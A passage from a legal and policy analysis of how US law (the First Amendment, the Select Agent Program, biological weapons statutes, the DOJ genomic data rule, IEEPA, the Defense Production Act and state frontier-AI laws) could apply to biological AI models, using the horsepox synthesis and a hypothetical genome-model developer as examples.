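Whether weights are speech would matter most for a law that simply forbade developers to publish certain weights. If a court treated the weights as functional, the ban would probably survive, as the ban on DVD-unlocking programs did in *Corley*. If the court applied strict scrutiny, the developer could argue that vetting recipients would protect the public while restricting less speech. The Justice Department concluded in 1997 that an indiscriminate ban on bomb-making information would face First Amendment problems, even though bombs, like viruses, can kill many people.

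New Jersey's law is easier to defend than a complete ban because it allows distribution to licensed recipients. Congress could similarly make it a crime to give the weights of specified models to anyone who has not passed a check. Unlike the EAR, this form of gated access would cover American recipients. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's phrase "may be used" was too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit replied that whether a file can program a printer is a question of fact. The question would be harder for weights, because further training can change what a model can do.

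A licence before publication would let the government judge each model separately, but it would also be a prior restraint if weights are speech. BIS's existing system would be a poor basis for it. Its 90-day limit for applications may be too long, since Jones thought even the State Department's 60-day limit was not particularly brief. ECRA also exempts BIS from most ordinary court review. Congress could address these problems by setting clear criteria and a short deadline, and by requiring the government to go to court to defend a refusal. Mark and Scher think that a system with suitable safeguards would probably survive, even if weights are speech. They expect courts to apply the much stricter standard from the Pentagon Papers case to a rule classifying AI research itself.

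The government might keep weights offline for years before a court reached these questions. The Fifth Circuit's reason for refusing Defense Distributed an injunction applies equally to weights. Another court might give more importance to the speech lost in the meantime, as Jones did. But a small developer might run out of money before learning whether the restriction was lawful.

A duty to vet users of a hosted service is the least vulnerable of the three rules to a First Amendment challenge, because it does not stop the company from publishing anything. It regulates how the company supplies a service, much as banking law requires banks to identify their customers. The company could still object that refusing a user restricts what that user can learn or write with the model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use models to create, and they treat requiring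 a company to get government approval before offering online access as a possible prior restraint.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring many pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny, although the law also burdened adults who had a right to see the material. The case only partly helps the government defend identity checks for biological models, because it rested on the states' long-established power to keep sexual material from children, and courts have recognised no similar power to keep biological information from adults.

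A vetting rule would therefore be legally safer if it required users to provide specific facts, such as their identity and institution, and gave them a quick way to appeal. NIH can reserve the right to refuse a data request for any reason because it holds the data. A government agency with the same discretion over who may use a private company's model would invite a First Amendment challenge.

If the duty covered only hosted services, a company could still avoid it by publishing its model's weights. To prevent this, Congress would also have to restrict publication, at least for the most dangerous models, and defend that restriction in court.

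## The Select Agent Program and the horsepox synthesis

Congress has already made vetting compulsory in one part of biology. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the US health and agriculture departments run together, nobody may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins without government approval. Private laboratories must comply even if they take no public money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no broader federal law on the subject with enforceable penalties.

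### Which pathogens the programme covers

A 1996 law regulated only transfers of dangerous pathogens between laboratories. Congress extended regulation to possession and use in 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators.

The statute, 42 U.S.C. 262a (reproduced on FindLaw), requires the health secretary to list each biological agent and toxin that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. The secretary must also consult scientific experts and review the list at least every two years. The agriculture department keeps a parallel list of threats to animals and plants.

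The programme's health regulations, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the Code of Federal Regulations, list 36 human threats, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and ricin. They list another eight, such as the anthrax bacterium, that are also on the agriculture department's list. The most dangerous agents are classed as "Tier 1" and require extra security. A laboratory must assess the character and reliability of staff before they work with a Tier 1 agent, and must keep monitoring them afterwards.

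### Registration, checks and inspections

A laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it may possess, use or transfer a select agent. The certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts no more than three years. The laboratory must appoint a responsible official who works on site. The government checks the official, the laboratory and, for a private company, anyone who owns at least half of it or manages its work with select agents.

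Each person with access also needs approval. The laboratory first decides whether someone has a legitimate need to handle the agent, then sends the person's details to the government, which searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. The law excludes "restricted persons", such as people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, and most citizens of countries the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. The health secretary may also refuse people whom an intelligence or law enforcement agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Anyone refused has 180 days to appeal.

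These checks are more specific than NIH's power to refuse a data request for any reason, so a similar rule for AI models would be easier to defend under the First Amendment. They also apply to Americans, unlike an export licence. But the programme deals with a small number of organisations. In 2022, 187 registered organisations had laboratories at biosafety level 3 and eight had laboratories at level 4, the highest level of containment. A hosted model might have tens of thousands of users, many of them in countries whose criminal records US officials cannot search.

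The regulations say that a person has access to an agent if they possess it or could gain possession of it. If Congress applied this definition to AI, a company's engineers would have access to the weights, but a customer who queried a hosted model would not. A rule for models would need a different definition of access to cover that customer.

The programme also controls every transfer. Sender and recipient must normally both be registered for the agent, officials must authorise the shipment in advance, and the recipient must confirm its arrival within two business days. Under an equivalent rule for model weights, a developer could not post them on a public website, because that would transfer them to people the government had not approved.

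Small amounts of toxin come under a lighter rule. A research team that never holds more than 1,000 milligrams of ricin, for example, does not have to register. Before passing any on, it must record the recipient's name, institution, contact details and legitimate need for the toxin. It must also report suspicious activity. Officials can demand these records without warning. Congress could adapt both sets of rules for AI models, requiring registration for anyone who holds the weights of the most dangerous ones and a record of identity and purpose for people who only use a hosted version.

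Officials may inspect a registered laboratory without notice and copy its records. Google's terms for model weights give it no such right.

### Penalties

The health department can suspend or revoke a registration, after which the laboratory must stop using the agent at once. It can also impose civil penalties, which the statute caps at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

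Under 18 U.S.C. 175b, which Congress first passed in 2001, a restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone else who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years. The same penalty applies to anyone who transfers an agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered, so suppliers have to find out who their customers are.

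Courts read these offences strictly. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing unregistered ricin because the statute referred to sections of the regulations that did not list ricin. The health department had moved its main list to another section years earlier. Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

### Why the programme does not cover a model

The statute regulates the "possession, use, and transfer" of listed agents and toxins. Those terms could describe what people do with a model, since a company possesses the weights, scientists use them and the company can transfer a copy. The difficulty is fitting a model within the terms "biological agent" and "toxin," whose definitions the statute takes from the criminal law on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 178.

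A biological agent is a microorganism or infectious substance, or a natural, engineered or synthesised component of one, that can cause disease, spoil food or water, or damage the environment. A toxin is the toxic material or product of a living thing, or a recombinant or synthesised molecule. A weights file is not a microbe or a molecule, and exposure to it does not cause illness.

The government's best argument would be that a file recording a virus's genome is a "component" of the virus, as the genome itself is. But under the definition the component itself must be able to cause harm, and a file cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. The argument is weaker still for model weights, which may not contain a complete copy of any virus's genome.

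Congress has extended these definitions to cover new ways of making dangerous material. In 1996 it added products "engineered as a result of biotechnology", and in 2002 it substituted wording that covers synthesised components. Neither change covered information about how to make such material.

The rule on genetic elements, 42 CFR 73.3(c), is the closest the regulations come to covering information. It covers DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if no virus yet exists. It also covers genetically modified listed agents and some synthetic DNA and RNA that codes for a listed toxin. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* addresses the rule to organisations that "create or use" such nucleic acids. These are physical molecules, so the rule does not cover a sequence on a computer.

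A registered laboratory must keep a listed virus locked up and record its identity in an inventory. The regulations give the GenBank accession number as one way to identify the virus. Anyone can use that number to download the genome from the public archive.

The hypothetical company can therefore store the genomes of listed viruses on its servers and train a model on them without registering. Suppose a customer asks the model to alter a listed virus and has DNA made from the answer. If that DNA can produce infectious virus, the customer must be registered to possess it, but the company that supplied the design still does not need to register.

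### Could the health department add models by regulation?

The statute lets the health department list only biological agents and toxins. The department could not add a model to the list unless a court accepted that a file can be a biological agent. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The listing criteria would weaken the department's case, because they include contagiousness and the availability of vaccines, which don't apply to a weights file.

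The programme also shares its definitions with the criminal law, so if a sequence file were a "biological agent" under the programme, it would presumably be one under the criminal law too. A biologist could then be prosecuted for having a virus genome on her laptop without a good enough reason. A court would be reluctant to let a health regulation expand a crime in this way.

The statute also tells the department to adopt security measures that prevent access to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. This power is part of the rules on people who transfer, possess or use the agents, and the hypothetical company does none of these things. Officials could still argue that a model capable of designing a listed virus gives its users a way to obtain one, but the same argument would let the department require licenses for virology textbooks.

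A narrower regulation for registered laboratories would have a better chance. These laboratories must already limit access to "select agent and toxin related information, files" and equipment to authorised people who need it for their work. The department could state that this requirement covers a model trained on a laboratory's unpublished measurements of a listed virus. The rule would not cover a company that works only with public sequences and keeps no pathogens, so covering the hypothetical company would take an act of Congress.

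### Horsepox

Even for physical viruses, whether the programme applies depends on which agents are on its list and where the work takes place. In March 2017 Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company, announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine from horsepox, a related virus that scientists had considered extinct for decades. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) describes how Tonix funded researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada to recreate the virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers published the work in January 2018.

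Horsepox does not infect people, but smallpox killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it in the 1970s. The only known stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, are in secure laboratories in Russia and the United States. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018), who carried out the horsepox synthesis, accept that a method for assembling horsepox could also be used to make variola. They argue that synthetic biology undermines any plan to control a virus by guarding the known stocks.

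Other specialists disagreed about whether the project was worthwhile. Koblentz thought the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case weaker. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the benefits did not justify the risks and called for stronger oversight of such work. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, used the dispute to examine how hard it is to predict what a discovery will lead to.

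The Select Agent Program could not have stopped the project because horsepox is not on its list. A laboratory in Texas could have done the same work without registering. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the case instead led the government and gene-synthesis companies to consider stricter screening of DNA orders.

Listing horsepox would not have been enough either, because the health department does not register laboratories in Canada. Tonix was an American company, but the statute regulates people who possess, use or transfer an agent, and Tonix had only paid for the work. It would have needed a registered laboratory to bring the virus into the United States. Canada has its own law on dangerous pathogens, the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, but US officials have no say in how Canada applies it.

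If a regime for AI models copied the programme, it would have the same weaknesses. If it covered only models that can design listed viruses, it would miss one that could make an unlisted animal virus dangerous to people. A company could also pay a foreign partner to train the model. Location would be an even greater problem for models than for viruses. A virus made in Edmonton has to cross the border in a package, but anyone in the United States can download weights from a Canadian server in minutes. The law would therefore have to regulate American developers and also forbid Americans to receive foreign weights without approval.

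Congress avoided both weaknesses when it wrote a separate law on smallpox. Since 2004, 18 U.S.C. 175c has made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to make, acquire or possess variola virus without the health department's authority. The definition of variola includes any derivative of the main strain that shares more than 85% of its gene sequence, so a few changes do not take a virus outside the law. The offence applies to US citizens abroad and to foreigners who commit it against Americans overseas. It does not appear to cover horsepox, which is a separate virus and not a derivative of variola. Congress could write such a broad ban because it found that private companies had no legitimate reason to hold variola, which it could not say of genome models because they have many good uses.

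### The biological weapons offences

The main weapons offence is in section 175 of the criminal code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*. It is a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess any biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Horsepox would count if someone developed it to cause harm. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The law also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and applies abroad if the offender or the victim is a US national.

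It is a lesser offence to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose. The maximum sentence is ten years, and prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to use the agent as a weapon. The government can also ask a court for a warrant to seize the agent, or for an injunction against someone preparing to commit the main offence.

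These laws could punish a person who uses a biological AI model to make a weapon. Prosecutors might be able to act before a virus is finished, because ordering materials to make a design from the model might amount to an attempt. But before anyone has a harmful purpose, the laws impose no duty to check who is using the model. When Congress passed the original act in 1990, it said it did not intend to restrict peaceful research.

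The developer could be liable if it knowingly helped a foreign state or an organisation make a weapon. Giving a model to a stranger without asking questions would not normally meet that test. A company that vets its users might take on more legal risk than one that publishes its weights, since it may learn of a user's plans and then face prosecution if it continues to help. Deliberately ignoring an obvious threat is no defence, but a company that posts its weights for anonymous download may never see the warning signs.

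### The July 2026 research policy

In July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which avoids one weakness of the Select Agent Program by defining dangerous research mainly by its results instead of by a list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven ways include making the agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. A project like the horsepox synthesis could therefore fall under the ban if it sought US federal money.

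The policy covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory, including one that a computer designed. But purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if scientists build models or use them to design new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". That term covers research in countries the government regards as a threat, and work outside the United States by institutions or people it has designated. A federally funded university may therefore train a model on human viruses, publish the weights and use the model to design new variants without breaching this ban. If it then proposed to make a variant that met the definition, it would need a review and might lose its funding.

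Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that a design on a computer may not work, which is a practical reason to wait. But developers cannot recall any model weights they publish in the meantime.

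The policy applies only to researchers and institutions that receive or seek federal money for the life sciences, so it does not bind the hypothetical company. Violators may lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act if they lie about complying. That act lets the government recover three times its losses.

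The policy covers some privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science funds must report any dangerous gain-of-function work that a company pays for there. If Tonix commissioned a project like horsepox from an American university today, the university might have to report it to its main federal funder. Organisations with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and are warned that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. That warning may matter to a company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but a company that sells a genome model to drug firms has less to lose.

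In a footnote, the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all US organisations. A working group will consider how to manage the risks of privately funded research. The policy leaves the Select Agent Program and export controls unchanged.

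## The Justice Department's rule on bulk human genomic data

The July 2026 research policy leaves out companies that take no federal money, but one US rule on genetic data already applies to them. Since 8 April 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has limited the access Americans may give certain foreign countries to large collections of personal data. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Department of Justice, 2025), which contains the program's regulations, covers US citizens anywhere, nearly everyone inside the United States and companies organised solely under US law. The regulations were still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*.

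The department wrote the rule to carry out an executive order that President Biden signed in February 2024. Officials feared that hostile governments would use Americans' data for spying, blackmail and tracking soldiers. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page also lists the development of AI and military capabilities as a concern, and describes the program as "effectively export controls". But the program's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), not ECRA, the statute for ordinary export controls.

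### Which data and which foreigners

The rule covers "human 'omic data", a term for large-scale measurements of the molecules in human cells. Genomic data are DNA sequences from all or part of a genome. The other categories cover RNA, proteins, and chemical changes that affect how genes work. The rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 US persons, other 'omic data on more than 1,000, and personal health data on more than 10,000.

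A company must add up everything it has supplied to the same foreign party over the previous 12 months, so it can't avoid the rule by splitting one sale into several. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule restricts dealings with their governments and with "covered persons". Covered persons include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons or the six governments, foreign employees of any of these companies or governments, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. The Attorney General may also designate others by name.

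Under the Justice Department's rule, where someone lives usually matters more than their citizenship. A Chinese citizen living in Boston counts as a US person, and a Russian citizen who lives in Germany and works for a German company is not normally a covered person. But under the deemed-export rule, a company may need a licence to show either of them controlled technology.

### Prohibited and restricted transactions

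The rule applies to data brokerage and to agreements with vendors, employees or investors. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal. The rule prohibits data brokerage with covered persons unless an exemption or licence applies.

For most kinds of data, the other three deals are only restricted, which means a company may go ahead if it meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. It must also investigate its business partners and have its compliance audited. These investigation and audit duties start in October 2025, according to NYU's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Foreign Access to Americans’ Sensitive Data* (2025).

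The rule offers no such option for human 'omic data, so it prohibits all four kinds of deal once the data pass the threshold. A US shop that met the security requirements could hire a technician in Shanghai to work on its customers' card records, but a DNA-testing company could not hire the same technician to maintain a database of customers' genomes, even if the technician saw only encrypted files. The company could apply to the Justice Department for a licence, and the department aims to respond within 45 days.

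A US company may sell bulk genomic data to a buyer in another foreign country, such as a European firm, only if the buyer promises not to sell or license the data to a covered person. The seller must report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. Google's AlphaFold 3 terms contain a similar ban on onward transfer, but Google chose to include it. The rule does not require the seller to ask what research the buyer plans to do.

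The rule exempts work done under a federal grant or contract, which reverses the pattern of the NIH system. It does not stop a hospital from sharing genomes with a Chinese laboratory as part of a federally funded project, but it bars a hospital using private money from paying the same laboratory for the same work. Federal funders can cover the exempted work with their own terms. NIH named the rule among the security directives behind its December 2025 proposal on controlled-access data.

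Unpaid collaboration also falls outside the definition of data brokerage. In one of the department's examples, an American scientist exchanges bulk 'omic data with a colleague in a country of concern while they write a paper together, and no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. The exchange would be prohibited if the colleague's university gave the American a grant that required the data in return.

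### When a licence to a model is a transfer of data

The department included two examples about AI systems that can reveal their training data. In the first, the US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, which the chatbot can reproduce in its answers. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The department treats this as prohibited data brokerage because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could use the chatbot to get the records.

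In the second example, a US subsidiary of a company in a country of concern licenses an algorithm from an online gambling company. The algorithm analyses users' personal identifiers and may reveal them. The subsidiary passes it to its parent so that the parent can extract the data. The department classes this as evasion, which the rule also prohibits.

These examples don't change the rule's text, but they show how the department reads it. The chatbot's subscribers never receive the weights, but the rule defines access to include the ability to read or obtain data through a cloud platform. It can therefore cover a hosted model without the dispute over "release" that surrounded the Anthropic letter. NIH's 2025 notice restricts every generative model trained on controlled data, whereas the Justice Department's examples depend on whether users can get the data out.

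### A model trained on 5,000 genomes

Suppose a US drug company pays volunteers for DNA samples and trains a generative model on the genomes of 5,000 Americans. It offers a firm in Shanghai a one-year licence to the model for $3 million. The firm is a covered person and the licence is a commercial deal, so the rule applies if the licence gives the firm access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans.

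The training set has 50 times as many people as the threshold, but the firm is buying only the model. On the reading that best fits the chatbot example, the threshold applies to the number of people whose data the firm could extract. The deal would then be prohibited if the model could reveal data on at least 101 of the 5,000 volunteers, or about 2%. A fragment of each person's data could be enough, because the definition of genomic data includes a subset of a person's genetic instructions. The department could argue instead that any leak from a bulk training set counts, and its examples do not rule out that stricter reading.

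The company would have to test the model to find out. It could give the model the beginning of one volunteer's sequence and check whether the model completes it correctly. A match would often prove little, since any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA and the same completion may be correct for millions of people. The company would need to look for rare variants and compare the results with those for people who were not in the training set.

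Suppose the tests show that the model can reveal data on 60 volunteers. On the first reading, the company could license it to the Shanghai firm. If six months later it supplied a new version that revealed data on 60 other volunteers, the total would reach 120 and the second deal would be prohibited.

The company could also change the model so that it leaks less, or sell a tool that takes a mutation and returns only a score for how harmful it is. Either step might make the deal lawful, and the Shanghai firm could then use the model for any purpose. The rule gives the company a reason to protect its volunteers' privacy, but not to ask what the firm intends to design.

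If the company went ahead with a prohibited licence, IEEPA would allow a civil penalty of up to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so the limit here would be $6 million. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Before imposing a civil penalty, the department must send notice of the proposed penalty and allow 30 days for a reply. The company can challenge the final decision in a federal district court.

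Enforcement began on 8 July 2025, after a 90-day grace period, according to Epstein Becker Green's *DOJ’s Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*. A model leaking data would be harder to detect than the sale of a database. The department can demand a company's records, but if nobody has tested the model, the records may not show what it can reveal.

### The models the rule leaves out

The definition of human 'omic data excludes "pathogen-specific data embedded in human 'omic data sets". If a laboratory sequences a swab from a patient with influenza, for example, the rule can cover the human genetic data but not the viral data. The rule separately excludes data that do not relate to an individual, so a company may sell a Chinese firm its private measurements of how mutations change a virus without breaching this rule.

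The rule therefore does not cover the models that most worry biosecurity specialists. It could cover a model that predicts inherited disease if users could extract enough of the human genomes the model was trained on. It would not cover the hypothetical company's genome model, which was trained on viruses that infect people, even if that model could suggest how to make one of them spread faster.

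Because the company used public archives, its model would fall outside the rule even if the training data included human DNA. The rule excludes data that are lawfully available through unrestricted, open-access repositories, such as the human genomes in the 1000 Genomes Project.

The rule also does not control access inside the United States. It does not cover a sale between two Americans, or a sale to the US subsidiary of a Chinese company, unless the parties are trying to evade the rule or the Attorney General has designated the subsidiary. Other federal law fills little of this gap. The Atlantic Council's *The US AI health data collision* (2026) notes that federal limits on using personal data to train AI cover only a few kinds of organisation, such as hospitals and health insurers.

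A developer might avoid the rule, as it can avoid the EAR, by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download free. The four kinds of deal the rule covers all involve some commercial or working relationship, and the developer may have none with the people who download the weights. The department could reply that an open licence is still a way of "licensing access" to any data the model reveals.

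### What IEEPA allows

A President could try to use IEEPA directly against biological AI models. The 1977 act requires the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The President may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The data program relies on an emergency that President Trump declared in 2019 over foreign threats to communications technology and President Biden later expanded. For biological models, a President could build on the emergency over weapons of mass destruction that President Clinton declared in 1994 and his successors have renewed.

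IEEPA would suit hosted models better than ECRA does in one respect. The Justice Department's rule defines property to include "services of any nature whatsoever", so the government would not have to show that answering a foreign user's question is an export. But IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the transaction, so, like export control, it would not ordinarily cover Americans who use an American company's model at home.

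Congress also barred the President from using IEEPA to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. In preliminary rulings in 2020, two federal judges blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok, partly because they thought the ban would probably violate this exemption.

The Justice Department's rule limits the exemption for informational materials to "expressive" works and excludes data that are "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". Under that interpretation, the exemption would probably not protect model weights. A developer could object that the statute exempts "information" without requiring it to be expressive, and a court would not have to defer to the department's view.

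The department also excludes from the exemption material that did not fully exist when the parties made their deal, such as a dataset built to a customer's order. Most of a model's answers would fail this test, since the model generates them after the user subscribes. Finished weights would pass it but could still lose the exemption, because IEEPA does not protect items under export controls that serve the government's policies against weapons proliferation. If BIS added biological models to its control list for that purpose, the President would have a stronger case for restricting them under IEEPA.

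President Trump relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that these words do not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties, and that no earlier President had used it to impose them.

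The ruling probably leaves the data program intact. Roberts gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what IEEPA allows, and the program prohibits transactions. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A ban on licensing a dangerous model to laboratories in the six countries would resemble the sanctions Presidents have long imposed under the act.

Requiring developers to get government approval for every foreign user of every biological model would be harder to defend. Three justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, said a President who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorisation from Congress, even in an emergency. The other three in the majority thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case, so this stricter test did not have a majority. But challengers could still cite the ruling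 if a President used IEEPA's general words to create a licensing system for a whole industry.

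## Laws that use computing thresholds: the 2023 US order, state laws and the EU AI Act

Since 2023, governments have also written rules for AI models. Many of these rules apply to models above a threshold of training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences than for other models. The order would have covered the hypothetical company's genome model, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

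### The biological threshold in the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these as models trained on broad data that have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its first example was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire a biological or other unconventional weapon. Safeguards against such uses did not exempt a model from the definition.

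The Secretary was supposed to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training used "primarily biological sequence data". At the rental price assumed earlier for the hypothetical company, a final training run would cost about $200 million at 10^26 operations and about $200,000 at 10^23.

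The company's run of 2 × 10^24 operations was 20 times the biological threshold. Its model probably counted as a dual-use foundation model, though the company might have objected that DNA alone is not broad data. The interim conditions applied to "any model" above the thresholds, and the biological threshold would have had little purpose if models trained mainly on sequences could never qualify.

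The order required a covered company to tell the government about its training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how it protected them, and what it found when it tested the model for dangerous abilities. It did not require the company to fix problems the tests found or to check its users, and the company could still publish the weights after reporting its results.

The order did not define "primarily", so a developer that trained a model on slightly more text than DNA could have argued that the 10^26 threshold applied. It also did not say whether "sequence data" included the three-dimensional structures used to train models such as AlphaFold 3.

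The order proposed identity checks only for foreign customers of US cloud companies. Cloud providers would have had to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover a foreign customer training a model of biological viruses unless the model could also help with cyberattacks.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

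The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. The Act binds private companies whether or not they take public money. Section 705 lets the President demand reports and records needed to administer the Act, and anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it did not complete the rule before Biden left office.

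Section 101 of the Act gives the President stronger powers. He can make companies accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of others. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities", on conditions he thinks necessary, to promote the national defence. An administration could argue that access to a hosted model is a service and allocate it only to vetted users. Unlike an export licence, such an order would cover Americans at home.

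That argument stretches a power meant to secure supplies the country needs. Congress also barred the President from using section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce and critical to defence. Anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost, so they are hard to describe as scarce. The government could reply that a hosted service is not a "material", but a court might well see a licensing system for AI users as an extraordinary power that Congress never clearly granted. Three justices applied that reasoning to tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

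The power over contracts suits testing better. The government could place an order for early access to a model and require the company to fill it before serving other customers. Officials would learn what the model can do but gain no say over who else used it. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of models chosen by their cyber abilities.

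### The definition that three states share

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, then amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

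All three laws cover "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output" and be able to do many different kinds of task. The laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

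These laws address harms from biological weapons, among others. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from sources other than foundation models, so it would not cover a virus genome in GenBank but might cover a new and more dangerous variant.

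### What the state laws require

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased weights. Any frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report when it releases a model and must tell the state about serious incidents. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours to report an incident, and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

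The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would add similar checks to the RAISE Act without changing its thresholds. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file statements identifying themselves and their main owners. The Department of Financial Services will run New York's scheme, with broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

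None of the three laws requires a developer to vet users. The release report must describe any general restrictions on using the model, but the developer need not have any. The laws can still make a voluntary gate enforceable. If a large developer's framework says that only approved scientists may use a model's virology abilities, and the developer then lets everyone use them, the state attorney general could sue it for breaking its own framework. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

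California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original law allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company that passes the computing threshold but has too little revenue to count as large has duties but does not face these penalties.

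### Why a genome model falls outside the state laws

The hypothetical company used one-fiftieth of the computing threshold in the state laws. To reach 10^26 operations, it would have to spend about $200 million on the final run instead of $4 million, which few developers of specialised models would have reason to do. Even then, it could argue that a model that reads and writes only DNA is not "designed for generality of output". If that argument failed, it would still not face the main penalties until its revenue passed $500 million.

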